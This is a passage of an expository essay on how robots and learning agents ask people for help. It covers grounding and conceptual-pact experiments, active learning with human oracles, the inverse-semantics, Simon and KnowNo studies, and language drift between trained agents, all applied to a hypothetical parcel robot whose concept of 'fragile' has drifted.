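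According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than treating the absence of complaints as proof. This evidence is usually an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits, such as an answer to a question. A reply is evidence of understanding only if someone who misunderstood would have replied differently. A bare "No" to the robot's question doesn't show how the worker understood it, because "No" fits any interpretation.

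Repeating the speaker's words is good evidence of understanding for some purposes. Callers to British directory enquiries read the telephone number back more than 70 per cent of the time, which is the right way to check digits. But a worker who typed "fragile" back to the robot would confirm only that she had read the word. If she typed "You mean, would it smash?", she would show how she had understood it, and a robot that could interpret her reply could correct any misunderstanding.

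### Why a short question suits speech better than a screen

Clark and Brennan argue that people minimise the total work both sides do, from when one person starts speaking until the other accepts what was said. They call this least collaborative effort. Speakers therefore often say something they know to be inadequate and let the partner help. They may use a try marker, which means saying a phrase with rising intonation to ask the listener to confirm it, or give an instruction in installments and wait for an "okay" after each one. A short, imperfect question is efficient as long as the partner can repair it with little effort.

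How much effort a repair takes depends on the medium, and Clark and Brennan list eight relevant features. Two people talking face to face share their surroundings, see each other and hear each other. Each receives words as the other produces them, both can send signals at the same time, and their turns stay in order. Email has none of these six features, but it has two that speech lacks: the reader can go back over a message, and the writer can revise it before sending. The robot's request resembles email. A puzzled worker would have to write back, wait, and then recall what the exchange was about, but the depot's screen doesn't let her write.

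In media like these, Clark and Brennan expect writers to avoid relying on the reader for repairs, to revise before sending, and to put more into each turn. An agent that sends one line and waits is behaving as if it were in a conversation. People don't notice the pause while someone writes them an email, so the robot could take two more seconds and write, "I plan to lift this bag by its top corner with the suction cup. Will the seam hold?" The worker has more to read but is less likely to need a second exchange.

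To revise a message well, the sender needs some idea of how the reader will interpret it. A robot with no sign that its category has drifted has no reason to replace the word "fragile", but it could still change the medium. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a man who gets no answer to an email about meeting at a restaurant may telephone instead. Similarly, the robot could call a worker over to the belt, where the worker would see the gripper above the bag and could point at the seam.

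### Naming shapes that have no names

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied this joint work using objects with no agreed names. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each student had the same 12 cards showing Tangram figures, black shapes built from seven simple pieces that vaguely resemble people or things. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. After each round, the experimenters told them which cards were out of place, gave both a new order and started again. The six rounds took about 25 minutes, and the pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

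Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating" with two arms sticking out in front. In the second round he tried "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising intonation, and by the sixth he needed only "the ice skater".

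Matchers contributed much to the early descriptions. In the first round, they asked for more description on 36 per cent of placements, and on 37 per cent they added their own and asked the director to confirm it. By the sixth round, these figures had fallen to 3 and 2 per cent. Sometimes the matcher's description replaced the director's. One director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed, and in the next round he used her description.

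Those two started with different ideas of the figure and still settled on the same card. Another pair never agreed on an idea, so the director called the figure "your monk and my machine-gun". Two parties can establish which thing they are talking about even if they think of it differently, provided both can pick it out. This is the most encouraging result for an agent whose concepts have drifted, since the robot and the worker could agree on which seam they mean without sharing a category that covers it.

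In the first round, directors described 42 per cent of the figures with both a likeness, such as a burning candle, and a literal account of the parts, such as a diamond on top of a column. The literal details helped the matcher find the right card, and the likeness supplied a short name for later. By the last round, 77 per cent of references used a likeness alone. An agent with a new category might likewise point out seams and corners on several parcels before proposing a name for what they have in common.

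The task was easier than a depot worker's in some ways. The matcher knew the answer was one of 12 cards, and every card she placed left fewer to choose from. The experimenters also reported mistakes after each round, so an unnoticed misunderstanding couldn't last long.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a speaker who uses a plain, confident phrase pressures the listener to accept it, because questioning it might offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent. Some listeners pretend to understand and trust that later talk will fill the gaps. "Is this fragile?" is such a phrase, and an employee may feel silly asking a robot what it means. The robot could make asking easier by adding, "I may be using this word differently from you."

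### Listeners who cannot answer back

A listener's replies also improve a speaker's descriptions. In 1966, Krauss and Weinheimer had some people describe abstract drawings to an active partner and others describe them into a tape recorder for a future partner. As Clark and Bangerter report, descriptions for an active partner shrank from an average of ten words to two as the speakers repeated them, while those for the tape recorder didn't shrink. Later studies found that descriptions made without feedback were also worse, and some were impossible to understand. An agent that writes its requests into a queue gets no feedback as it writes, like the people with the tape recorder.

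In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, Schober and Clark (1989) tested listeners who could hear a conversation but not reply. These overhearers tried to arrange figures by listening to a director explain the arrangement to a matcher. They heard every word but placed fewer figures correctly than the matcher did, and those who began listening in the third round did worse than those who had listened from the start. A director stops explaining once the matcher has understood, even if an overhearer has not. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes conversation partners as actively constructing an understanding that overhearers only passively receive.

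An engineer who reads a robot's log is an overhearer. The usual classification, which *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* takes from Clark's later work, includes people who listen in later. The log may contain everything the robot wrote, but the robot wrote none of it in response to the engineer's questions. If the robot has kept learning, asking it now can't make up for this, because its answer may reflect its current categories rather than the ones it had when it wrote the log. Someone the robot asks directly is an addressee and can normally ask it questions in return. The worker at the depot's yes-or-no screen is also an addressee, but she is no more able to clear up a misunderstanding than the engineer is.

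Overhearers still understand a good deal. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) showed outsiders chat messages from online figure games and asked them to choose which of 12 shapes the players meant. The outsiders were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing, though the original players did better. An engineer with that success rate would get a fair idea of what the robot had been doing but shouldn't base instructions on it.

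To find out why the original players did better than outsiders, Boyce and colleagues picked ten games with strongly private vocabularies and showed each outsider every message from one game. Reading the messages in their original order, rather than shuffled, multiplied the odds of a right choice by about 2.2. Having played in the game multiplied them by about another 4.4. Some of this second advantage could be effort, since players may have tried harder than outsiders. The result still suggests that reading a complete log in order is a poor substitute for taking part and being able to ask questions. Outsiders also had more trouble with descriptions that differed from those of other groups, so people may also struggle with the logs of an agent whose vocabulary has moved away from everyone else's.

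### Private labels and agreed ones

A label may work less well for other people than for the person who made it. In 1968, Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer had people name colours, either for their own later use or for someone else's. When the participants later matched names to colours, they did best with the names they had chosen themselves. With other people's names, they did better if the names had been meant for someone else to use. Fussell and Krauss (1989) had students describe 30 abstract line drawings for a friend. Four weeks later, the students tried to identify the drawings from their own descriptions, from their friend's, and from descriptions that a stranger had written for somebody else. Their own descriptions again worked best, and their friend's had only a slight advantage over the stranger's.

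So an agent's success with its own labels doesn't show how well they will work for its helpers. The parcel robot's category has come to suit its own lifting, without being adapted for a reader. The experiments with friends also suggest that familiarity helps little if the reader can't reply, so a robot might work beside the same people for a year and still write questions that confuse them.

Partners who can reply to each other can also settle on a term together. Brennan and Clark (1996) called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of something in a certain way. In an experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, pairs worked with a set of pictures that included three shoes, and called one of them, for example, "the dress shoe". A later set contained only that shoe, so "the shoe" would have been enough, but most speakers went on saying "the dress shoe". The more firmly a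 pair had established the term, the longer they kept it. Speakers tended to drop it when they had a new partner.

Pacts could help a robot that has regular helpers. If the robot and the day shift agreed to call overfilled bags "corner-splitters", they could use the term for months. The night shift would need the long explanation again, and an engineer who found "corner-splitter" in the log would face the same problem as the outsiders in Boyce and colleagues' study. Two trained agents that adapt to each other may also settle on terms, with no person in the conversation to keep them understandable.

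A pact can also hide drift. Galati and Brennan (2010) note that partners who converge on a term can use it to signal that they believe they are talking about the same thing from the same perspective. According to Clark and Bangerter, a director who switched from the established "the ice skater" to "the ballerina" would imply that the old way of seeing the figure needed replacing. Listeners can also reasonably infer from an unchanged word that the speaker's view hasn't changed. So when the robot kept using the word "fragile", the staff had a reason to believe that it still meant the same thing. The experiments don't test this danger, because the participants' idea of a dress shoe was unlikely to change during a session.

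### What talk can repair and what it may not

The people in these experiments could all see the same figures, spoke the same language and had reason to cooperate. These conditions may hold less fully for a robot and its helpers.

Sharing a language helped the students more than sharing a dictionary. The name "the ice skater" helps only a listener who knows roughly what a skater looks like. Boyce and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, could take the outsider's place. It picked the right figure 31 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent once they had trained a further component on descriptions from the games. A machine can therefore recover much of what people mean by such names, though less than other people can. But this is little evidence of how well people would understand names that a machine made up, which is the harder problem for help requests.

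People can also be less motivated to cooperate outside the laboratory. The students' only task for 25 minutes was to get the cards right. A depot worker answers the robot between other tasks, and each clarifying question takes up her time but mostly benefits the robot's record. The experiments probably overstate how much effort she will make.

Shared perception matters most because it determines which misunderstandings a worker and a robot can resolve through grounding. If the worker is unsure which parcel, seam or corner the robot means, either of them can propose an answer and check it against something both can perceive. Grounding may not resolve a disagreement over a distinction that only one of them can perceive.

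Suppose, in a variation on the figure task, that two of the 12 figures differ only by a small notch, and that a printing fault has removed the notch from the matcher's cards. She would have to guess which of the two was which, however long the pair talked. She would get both right half the time and both wrong the other half, so if she placed every other card correctly, her average score would be 11 out of 12, or 92 per cent. That score would look like good communication, even though she was guessing about the one distinction that mattered. She would at least know that she was guessing, because she would see two identical cards, and she could tell her partner.

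Workers in the depot see parcels one at a time. Two bags may look the same on the screen even though the gripper's force sensor detects a torn lining in one of them. A worker who sees the bags two hours apart has no chance to notice that she can't tell them apart, so she answers the robot's question about each with equal confidence. The robot could give her the matcher's advantage by showing both pictures together and asking which bag is more likely to split, with a button for "They look the same to me". If she pressed it, the robot could stop relying on her judgement of the picture and call her to the belt to pull at the two linings. Once she had felt the difference, they could agree on a name for it.

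## Experiments in which learning machines and robots ask people for help

The bag with the torn lining is a real object, so a worker can go and examine it by hand. Some learning programs can also ask about cases they make up, and in the early 1990s one such program produced questions that nobody could answer reliably.

### Questions about things nobody had ever seen

In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labelled, instead of learning from whatever examples it is given. Baum and Lang first tried this on artificial problems in which one neural network had to learn to imitate another. On the larger problems, ordinary training produced networks that fit only 90 per cent of their training examples after 150 hours of computing. Letting the program invent inputs and request their labels offered a way around this, because the network being imitated could label any input exactly.

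In 1992 the same two researchers replaced the network with people and the artificial problem with handwritten digits. They reported the outcome in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*, where an oracle is whoever answers the program's questions. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, recount that the program typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered very inconsistently. Settles, in a survey of active learning, describes many of the images as artificial hybrids with no natural meaning.

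The program was doing what its designers intended. A learner gains most from a question whose answer it can't predict. If it gives equal chances to 5 and 7, a correct answer supplies one bit of information, but if it is already 99 per cent sure, the answer supplies only 0.08 bits on average. To find the boundary between the two digits, a program can start with a clear 5 and a clear 7, ask about the image halfway between them, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Ten correct answers locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Most of those ten questions concern images that barely differ from one another and look like neither digit. People learn digits from written examples, which don't include such blends, so there is no established boundary between a 5 and a 7. Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists find people inconsistent about the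 exact boundaries of concepts in general.

The value of a question therefore depends on how well people can answer it. If the learner is evenly split between two answers but people are right only 60 per cent of the time, their answer supplies about 0.03 bits. If the learner is 90 per cent sure and people are right 95 per cent of the time, their answer supplies about 0.30 bits, ten times as much. A program that selects questions only by its own uncertainty will choose the first question.

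Later methods avoid the blurred images by choosing questions from a stream or collection of real examples. Settles also describes a laboratory robot that gets its answers from experiments instead of people. It designs and runs experiments on yeast and reads the results, and its materials cost about a hundredth as much as those for experiments chosen at random. The parcel robot might similarly pull gently on a seam before asking anyone for help. But using real examples doesn't fix a mismatch between the robot's categories and people's. An overfilled bag can lie exactly on the robot's boundary between two categories when the staff see that it is obviously a bag of T-shirts, and unlike the 1992 images, it wouldn't look strange to them.

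Angluin and colleagues compared a helper who sometimes answers "I don't know" but is otherwise right with a helper who sometimes answers wrongly. Both give the same answer however often the learner repeats a question. A misread word has this effect too, because the depot's staff will say every time that a bag of T-shirts isn't fragile. With either helper, the learner can also propose a complete rule and receive a correct counterexample if it is wrong. Any class of concepts that can be learned efficiently from the helper who makes mistakes can also be learned efficiently from the one who admits ignorance. For one class, the number of questions needed with the helper who makes mistakes isn't bounded by any polynomial in the number needed with the one who admits ignorance. This is a worst case, but it supports giving the staff an "I don't know what you mean" button.

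In one version of their theory, the learner may classify the "I don't know" cases however it likes, on the grounds that it doesn't matter what anyone calls a blur. That reasoning doesn't apply to a seam, which will hold or split whatever anyone calls it.

### A robot that models its listener

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of small wheeled robots that worded their requests using a model of the people who would answer them. The digit program had chosen its questions without such a model.

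The robots assembled IKEA's LACK table by following a plan of 48 steps, which takes about ten minutes if nothing fails. Something failed about every two minutes. A motion-capture system tracked each robot, person and furniture part, and each step had conditions that had to hold before and after it. If a robot tried to pick up a leg and the tracking showed that it wasn't holding one, the robots stopped. The software then looked up an action a person could take to fix the problem, and searched for a sentence that would get the person to do it.

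Candidate sentences came from a small grammar with verbs such as "give" and "flip", noun phrases such as "the white leg", and prepositions such as "near" and "under". To score them, Tellex and colleagues took a model built to follow people's commands and ran it in reverse. The model estimates how well each phrase fits each object, place or action in the scene. They trained it on 326 requests that online workers wrote after watching videos of people handling furniture parts.

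They tried two scoring rules. The first picks the sentence that best fits the intended action. It favours short sentences, because each added phrase multiplies the score by another number no greater than one. "The white leg" therefore always scores at least as well as "the white leg on the black table", even with several white legs in view. The second rule estimates the chance that a listener would arrive at the intended action:

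score of a sentence = (total fit of the readings with the intended action) ÷ (total fit of all possible readings)

A robot might need the white leg on the black table when there is also another white leg and a black one in the scene. "Give me the white leg" might fit the needed leg with a value of 0.9, the other white leg with 0.9 and the black one with 0.1, for a score of 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.47. "Give me the white leg on the black table" might have fits of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, for a score of 0.84. The first rule picks the shorter sentence, and the second picks the longer one. Because the second rule takes much more computing, the robots applied it only to the sentences that did best under the first.

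Tellex and colleagues tested the wording of the requests online before trying it with real robots. Workers saw a picture of a scene with one request and chose which of five videos showed the requested action, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The requests in the table are all for the same action in one of the scenes.

| How the robot chose its words | Example | Right video chosen, all scenes |
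|---|---|---|
| Fixed plea | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Best fit to the action | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
| Model of the listener | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | An instruction to take the leg lying on the table and put it in the robot's hand | 94% |

The listener model brought a statistically significant improvement, but the best-fit rule's small lead over the templates could have been chance. Plain English was good enough for the task, as the researchers' own sentences showed, so the robot was limited by its grammar and its model of how people understand language. Many workers, for example, confused the leg "near" the black table with the one "under" it.

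In the test with real robots, 16 people sat behind a whiteboard with an assembly job of their own and helped when a robot asked. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard sentences chosen with the listener model. The second group made 78 per cent of its interventions without an error, compared with 57 per cent for the first. It also met 80 per cent of requests within a minute, compared with 70 per cent, and took an average of 25 seconds instead of 33 on requests other than handing over a part, but with so few people these two differences in speed could be chance. The second group rated the robots as much better at communicating their needs. The experimenters had to step in 34 times during the trial to protect the hardware or break a software loop.

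When the request was only "Help me", people online did no better than guessing, but people in the room fixed 70 per cent of the problems. Those in the room had a list of actions that might help, could see the half-built table, and could keep trying things until the robot said, "Thank you, I'll take it from here." The extra attempts took time and counted as errors, but they let people recover from a request with almost no content. The parcel robot's screen allows only one button press, so a worker who misreads "fragile" can't try again and never learns whether the bag split.

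The method needs a list of objects shared by the robot and the person helping it. The engineers supplied this list by deciding which parts to track and which nouns to put in the grammar. If the robot had learned a category for itself, such as bags that split when lifted by one corner, the grammar would have no noun for it, and the search would return the best available sentence even though none would be right.

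The method also needs an accurate model of the listener, which drift could damage without anyone noticing. A robot can use the same model of word meanings to interpret people and to predict how they will interpret what it says. If training on breakages changes the meaning of "fragile" in that model, the robot will simulate a listener who shares its new category, and "Is this fragile?" will get a nearly perfect score. It seems safer to keep the listener model separate from the planning model and to update it only from what people say and do. "Is this fragile?" would then score badly for an overfilled bag. If no sentence scored above the depot's break-even accuracy of 90 per cent, the robot would have a reason to try something other than words.

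### What to add to a question, and what to ask about

A robot can also add information to its question. *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) examines whether people answer more accurately when the robot includes details such as the context or how uncertain it is. Follow-up experiments by the same group compared four additions: the robot's surroundings, its own guess, its uncertainty about the guess, and information about the sensors it used to make the guess. In one experiment a toy robot asked about the shapes of building blocks, and in the other a mobile robot asked where it was. The same combination of additions produced the most accurate answers in both, and those answers were more accurate than the ones given with the combination that a group of specialists in human-robot interaction had expected to work best. This suggests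 that designers should test their robots' questions on the people who will answer them.

The most useful thing a robot with a drifted category can add to its question is probably a guess about what will happen. If it says "I think this bag will split", a worker who thought the question was about breakable contents would be puzzled, and might then notice that she had misread it. "I am 60 per cent sure that this is fragile" would help less, because she would still misunderstand the word "fragile". With either kind of guess, a busy person may be tempted simply to agree.

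*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three kinds of question a robot can ask while learning a skill. In a label question, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration question, it sets up a starting position and asks the person to show it what to do from there. In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the height of the bottle matters when pouring.

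In a first study of how people ask questions, twelve participants learned four tasks from short videos, such as stacking coloured discs that stood for a sandwich, and could question an experimenter while they learned. They asked an average of 41 questions each. Of these, 82 per cent were about features, 14 per cent were requests for a label and only 4 per cent were requests for a demonstration. About four fifths of all the questions were yes-or-no questions.

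Then 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two questions that the researchers had written in advance. Thirteen of the 18 people found the feature questions the smartest. Ten found the label questions the easiest to answer, although the three kinds didn't differ significantly in ease. People took about 3 seconds to answer a label question, 7 for a feature question and 24 for a demonstration. The average for feature questions was high because a few people, all non-native speakers of English, didn't understand them and the experimenter had to repeat them.

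A feature question works only if the feature means something to the person. Cakmak and Thomaz take the idea from document sorting, where a program can ask whether a particular word is a strong sign of a topic. Words work well for this because people already understand them. A robot's features may have technical names and arbitrary numbers for values, and Cakmak and Thomaz consider feature questions the hardest kind for a robot to generate in a form people can interpret. The parcel robot has the same problem because it is unsure about a feature that it learned from breakages and that no one has a word for.

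Most participants replied to Simon with a plain yes or no. Some also said in the questionnaire that they had left out a condition because they didn't trust the robot to understand it. One had told Simon "yes" although the movement would work only with a full box of cereal. A robot that can handle "sometimes" or "it depends" might hear such conditions.

### Asking without words

People often point or act something out when they lack a word for it. In the first of Cakmak and Thomaz's experiments, participants used a gesture or an action with 59 per cent of their feature questions. A participant would ask whether the grip mattered while gripping the block in several ways, or hold up a green disc and ask whether the top one had to be green. Such actions were more common for tasks about movement, which is hard to describe, than for tasks about arranging objects.

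Simon used the same method. It showed the bottle in several orientations while asking whether it had to keep the starting one, so it never had to explain the "x-axis" of its hand. The parcel robot could lift a bag slightly by the corner, put it down, lift it by the middle and ask, "Does it matter which?" The worker would see the seam stretch in one case but not the other, and could tell the robot what it needed to know even if she never learned what category it was using.

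Label questions need even less shared vocabulary, because the robot only has to do something and ask whether it was right. They can also reveal options that people would not think of showing. One of Simon's ways of pouring cereal was valid, but no participant had demonstrated it, probably because it was awkward to move the arm by hand into the position it required. But the robot has to act before it gets the answer, and a wrong attempt spills the cereal. A "no" also doesn't identify which part of the movement was wrong, so Cakmak and Thomaz suggest performing the skill in short pieces and asking after each.

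If the robot can't safely try anything, it can ask for a demonstration. Cakmak and Thomaz cite earlier systems in which a robot requests one whenever it reaches a state it is uncertain about, and another system in which the teacher moves some of the robot's joints while the robot moves the rest. In the depot, a worker could steer the arm through one difficult lift. This gets the parcel into the cage even if neither side understands the other's categories, so handing over control is a reasonable last resort when every sentence the robot could use to ask for help scores badly.

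A demonstration doesn't show why the worker moved as she did. A worker who steers the cup away from the corner of a bag may be avoiding the seam, a wet patch or a label that she wants to keep readable. The robot will store the movement under its own categories. If its model has merged boxed laptops with boxed books, and a worker shows it that a particular laptop must go on top of the pile, it may start putting books on top as well, or average the new demonstration with old ones in which books went to the bottom. Several demonstrations with contrasting parcels would help more than one, but at 24 seconds each they soon take up a lot of time.

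### KnowNo and the timing of questions

A robot also has to decide when to interrupt people. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) proposes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?* (2024) describes the method as measuring the fuzziness of human language and using that measurement to determine when robots should ask for further directions. For example, "Pick up the bowl" is clear with one bowl on the table but much less clear with three.

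The language model first turns the situation into a multiple-choice question. It proposes several next actions, adds an option for anything not on the list, and gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be too high or too low, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a shortlist with a known error rate.

The method needs past cases in which people have marked the right option. Suppose there are 99 of them and the designers want the shortlist to contain the right option 90 per cent of the time. They sort the probabilities that the model gave to the right options from highest to lowest and use the 90th, which might be 0.25, as the threshold. The shortlist for a new case then consists of every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the probability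 of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the top 90 and reaching the threshold. If the shortlist has a single option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

For an overfilled bag, the model might give 0.55 to lifting with the cup, 0.35 to lifting with the clamp and 0.10 to everything else. Two options make the shortlist, so the robot asks for help. The argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model will produce longer shortlists and more questions.

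The guarantee is an average over cases. If overfilled bags make up a tenth of all parcels, the shortlist could contain the right option for 95 per cent of the other parcels and only 45 per cent of the bags, and still reach 90 per cent overall. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and continued learning undermines this. Once the robot has updated its model, the old scores no longer predict the new ones well, and the engineers need to recalibrate with fresh examples.

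Even perfect calibration would not ensure that people understand the options. The guarantee is only that the right option is on the shortlist, and the robot succeeds only if the person picks it. If the robot asks about 40 per cent of parcels and the staff misread the options in a quarter of those cases, misreadings could cause failures on another 10 per cent of parcels. The assured success rate would then fall from 90 to 80 per cent, even though the robot asked every question at the right time. The ask-for-help theorem of Plaut and colleagues also does not ensure that the person understands the question.

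Recalibration could even conceal the problem. If the options are "treat as fragile" and "treat as not fragile", and the staff mark the right ones, the new threshold will reflect the staff's meaning of the word. The shortlist will reliably contain the option the staff would choose, whether or not that option prevents breakage. Options that name actions, such as the two grips, avoid some of this problem, and engineers can check which actions lead to breakages.

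KnowNo also treats different kinds of doubt alike, since a shortlist with two options looks the same whichever kind produced it. A person who said "the bowl" usually had one bowl in mind and can point to it, but a person who said "fragile" may never have considered a bag with a weak seam, and so may have no earlier intention to report. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, find that researchers define these three terms in contradictory ways, which makes their experiments hard to compare.

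### Asking strangers

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the helper always replies, but passers-by often did not in a 2025 field study by Liang and colleagues. A remote operator steered a robot and asked them for directions to places such as lifts and water fountains. When the robot's screen showed the operator's face, 34 of 51 people gave directions. When it showed a sound wave and the voice was robotic, so that the robot seemed autonomous, 34 of 151 did.

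Most refusals were polite. The harshest refusal, in which someone told the robot to die, came when the operator's face was visible. Some helpers went beyond the request and offered to walk the robot to its destination or open doors for it, mostly when they could see a person on the screen.

The directions themselves didn't differ detectably between the two versions. A mobile robot might represent a route as angles and distances, but only 3 of the 68 sets of directions contained any such measurements. Even when people thought they were talking to a machine, they said "that way" or "past the tables", usually while pointing, as they might have to another person. Liang and colleagues didn't check whether the directions were correct, so the study can't show how often a robot would have arrived. But it suggests that helpers can't be relied on to translate for a robot whose concepts have drifted.

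### Finding out where two models differ

In a home, the same person can help a robot every day and has good reason to understand it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, worked with a robotic arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The person, rather than the robot, asks questions, such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model then compares the question with the robot's records to find where the person's picture of the situation differs from the robot's.

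The system distinguishes five cases:

- The robot has no such object in its database. It may never have learned what a pineapple is.
- It knows the object but hasn't detected one in the current scene.
- It has never learned the action, such as cutting an apple.
- It knows the action but believes that a condition for it isn't met. It may refuse to pour because it believes that it isn't holding the flask.
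- There is no difference after all, and the robot can do what the person wants.

The robot searches in turn its object database, its list of available actions, its record of the current scene and its list of blocked actions, and explains the first discrepancy it finds. The person can then disagree. If the robot says that it can't open the microwave because the door is already open, and the person replies that the door is closed, the system overwrites its record. If the cameras have missed an object, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the object to its records and asks the person to steer the gripper towards it, so that the arm's position gives the object's location. The person can't add new objects to the database or new skills to the list of actions this way, because teaching them to the robot often takes an expert.

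Besch and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 recorded situations in a simulated copy of the robot. It correctly explained every failure to detect an object and 79 per cent of unmet conditions, and 78 per cent of its suggestions for recovery were right. The same kind of model did considerably worse when it had the camera image but no access to the robot's records. One of the researchers and a language model graded the answers. No users took part, so the test didn't measure how well people would understand the explanations.

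Many of the mistakes came from misread names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes misinterpreted the name as an IKEA bag. When the researchers supplied a dictionary of such terms, accuracy on unmet conditions rose from 79 to 92 per cent. The gain is four or five answers out of 33, but an improvement is what one would expect. The researchers could write the dictionary because they knew the name meant a cabinet, whereas nobody could look up the parcel robot's new category in the same way.

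"Ikea_bagganas" is also an odd enough name to make an engineer suspicious. The search would miss a familiar name whose meaning had changed. If a worker asked the parcel robot, "Why can't you lift this fragile parcel?", the system would find "fragile" in the records, match it to her word and look for some other difference. If it found none, it would report the fifth case, in which the two models match. To catch the mismatch, it would have to compare which parcels the robot and the worker each count as fragile. It could show her a few that the robot classifies as fragile and ask whether she would too.

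None of the five cases covers a word that the robot and the person understand differently, because Besch and colleagues assume that the robot's symbols have their ordinary English meanings. Most of the other studies also rely on concepts or wording that came from people. Engineers chose the furniture parts that the assembly robots tracked, researchers wrote Simon's questions, and a human operator spoke for the robot that asked for directions. KnowNo's options come from a language model trained on human text. These experiments can therefore show how to word a request, what to add to it and when to send it, but they don't test what happens when the robot's categories change while people's stay the same.

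The digit program comes closest to testing drift, because its questions came from boundaries it was learning for itself, but people had no earlier successful exchanges with it that could have misled them. A test of drift would have to let a robot work and learn for some months while the same helpers answered its questions. The researchers would need to record which parcel each question concerned, what the helper thought the question meant, and whether the answer led to the right grip.

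## Training experiments in which an agent's language changes

Researchers can track changes in language most closely when both speakers are programs, because they can store all of the thousands of messages exchanged. A typical experiment starts with a network that has learned English from human examples. The researchers train it further by rewarding success at a task, then compare its messages with its original English.

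### Three kinds of language drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a guessing game with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. A speaker network and a listener network saw the same two pictures, but only the speaker knew which was the target. The speaker sent a message, the listener picked a picture, and both received a reward if the pick was right. Picking at random would have succeeded half the time.

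One speaker began with no English, only 100 meaningless symbols. After training, its own listener picked the correct picture from the harder pairs 98 per cent of the time. People who read the same messages were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Most of the other speakers began as English captioners, and Lazaridou and colleagues sorted the problems that can arise in such language into three kinds.

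In structural drift, messages stop being grammatical. One speaker wrote "it is camping" and then repeated the last word over and over. A parcel robot with structural drift might ask, "Bag bag corner lift lift?" The staff would know at once that they didn't understand the question.

Semantic drift occurs when a word no longer fits what it describes. For example, one speaker agent wrote "tree" where it should have written "ground". A help request shows the same drift if an agent asks "Is this fragile?" about a bag of T-shirts with a weak seam.

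In pragmatic drift, the sentence is grammatical and true, but the speaker's training partner takes more from it than anyone else would. In one test, the listener had to choose between two pictures, and the speaker's message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both. A person could only guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. Perhaps the phrase had come to stand for a yellow hat, or for a darker picture. Suppose the depot robot had trained with a simulated helper and now says, "This bag is full. What should I do?" In training, the robot said this only about bags with weak seams, and the simulated helper learned to answer "Use the clamp". A worker would agree that the bag is full and might tell the robot to put it in the cage.

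A pair that trains together can reach such a private meaning in small steps. Suppose the speaker happens to mention a hat slightly more often when the target is the darker picture. A listener that favours darker pictures when it receives "hat" then wins slightly more often, and training strengthens the habit. The speaker now wins more by mentioning hats for dark pictures, so training strengthens that too. The reward depends only on the listener's pick, so whether a third party would understand the message doesn't affect it. Lazaridou and colleagues compare the result to the conceptual pacts people form, but a stranger can usually still understand the words in a human pact, such as "the dress shoe", well enough to find the object.

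One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift can occur alone by letting the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was true and in good English. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, people picked the right picture 92 per cent of the time and the trained listener 88 per cent. When training could also change how the speaker and listener processed the pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88.

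Automatic checks can catch some drift. A language model trained on ordinary text will rate ungrammatical messages as improbable, and a captioning model will do the same for messages that don't fit the picture. A message with only pragmatic drift passes both checks. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate this kind of drift from how much better the trained listener does than people, which requires showing the messages to people. An engineer reading the depot's log would see nothing wrong with "This bag is full" next to a picture of a full bag.

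### Holding words to their meanings

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, set up a translation game between two networks. One translated French picture captions into English, and the other translated that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. During the game, the French-to-English network's reward depended on the probability the other network assigned to the correct German, so the English in between was free to change. Lee and colleagues scored both steps with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

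They then added two more rewards, one for fluency and one for perceptual grounding. A language model trained on English text scored the fluency, and a network that matches captions with pictures scored how well the English fitted the original photograph.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
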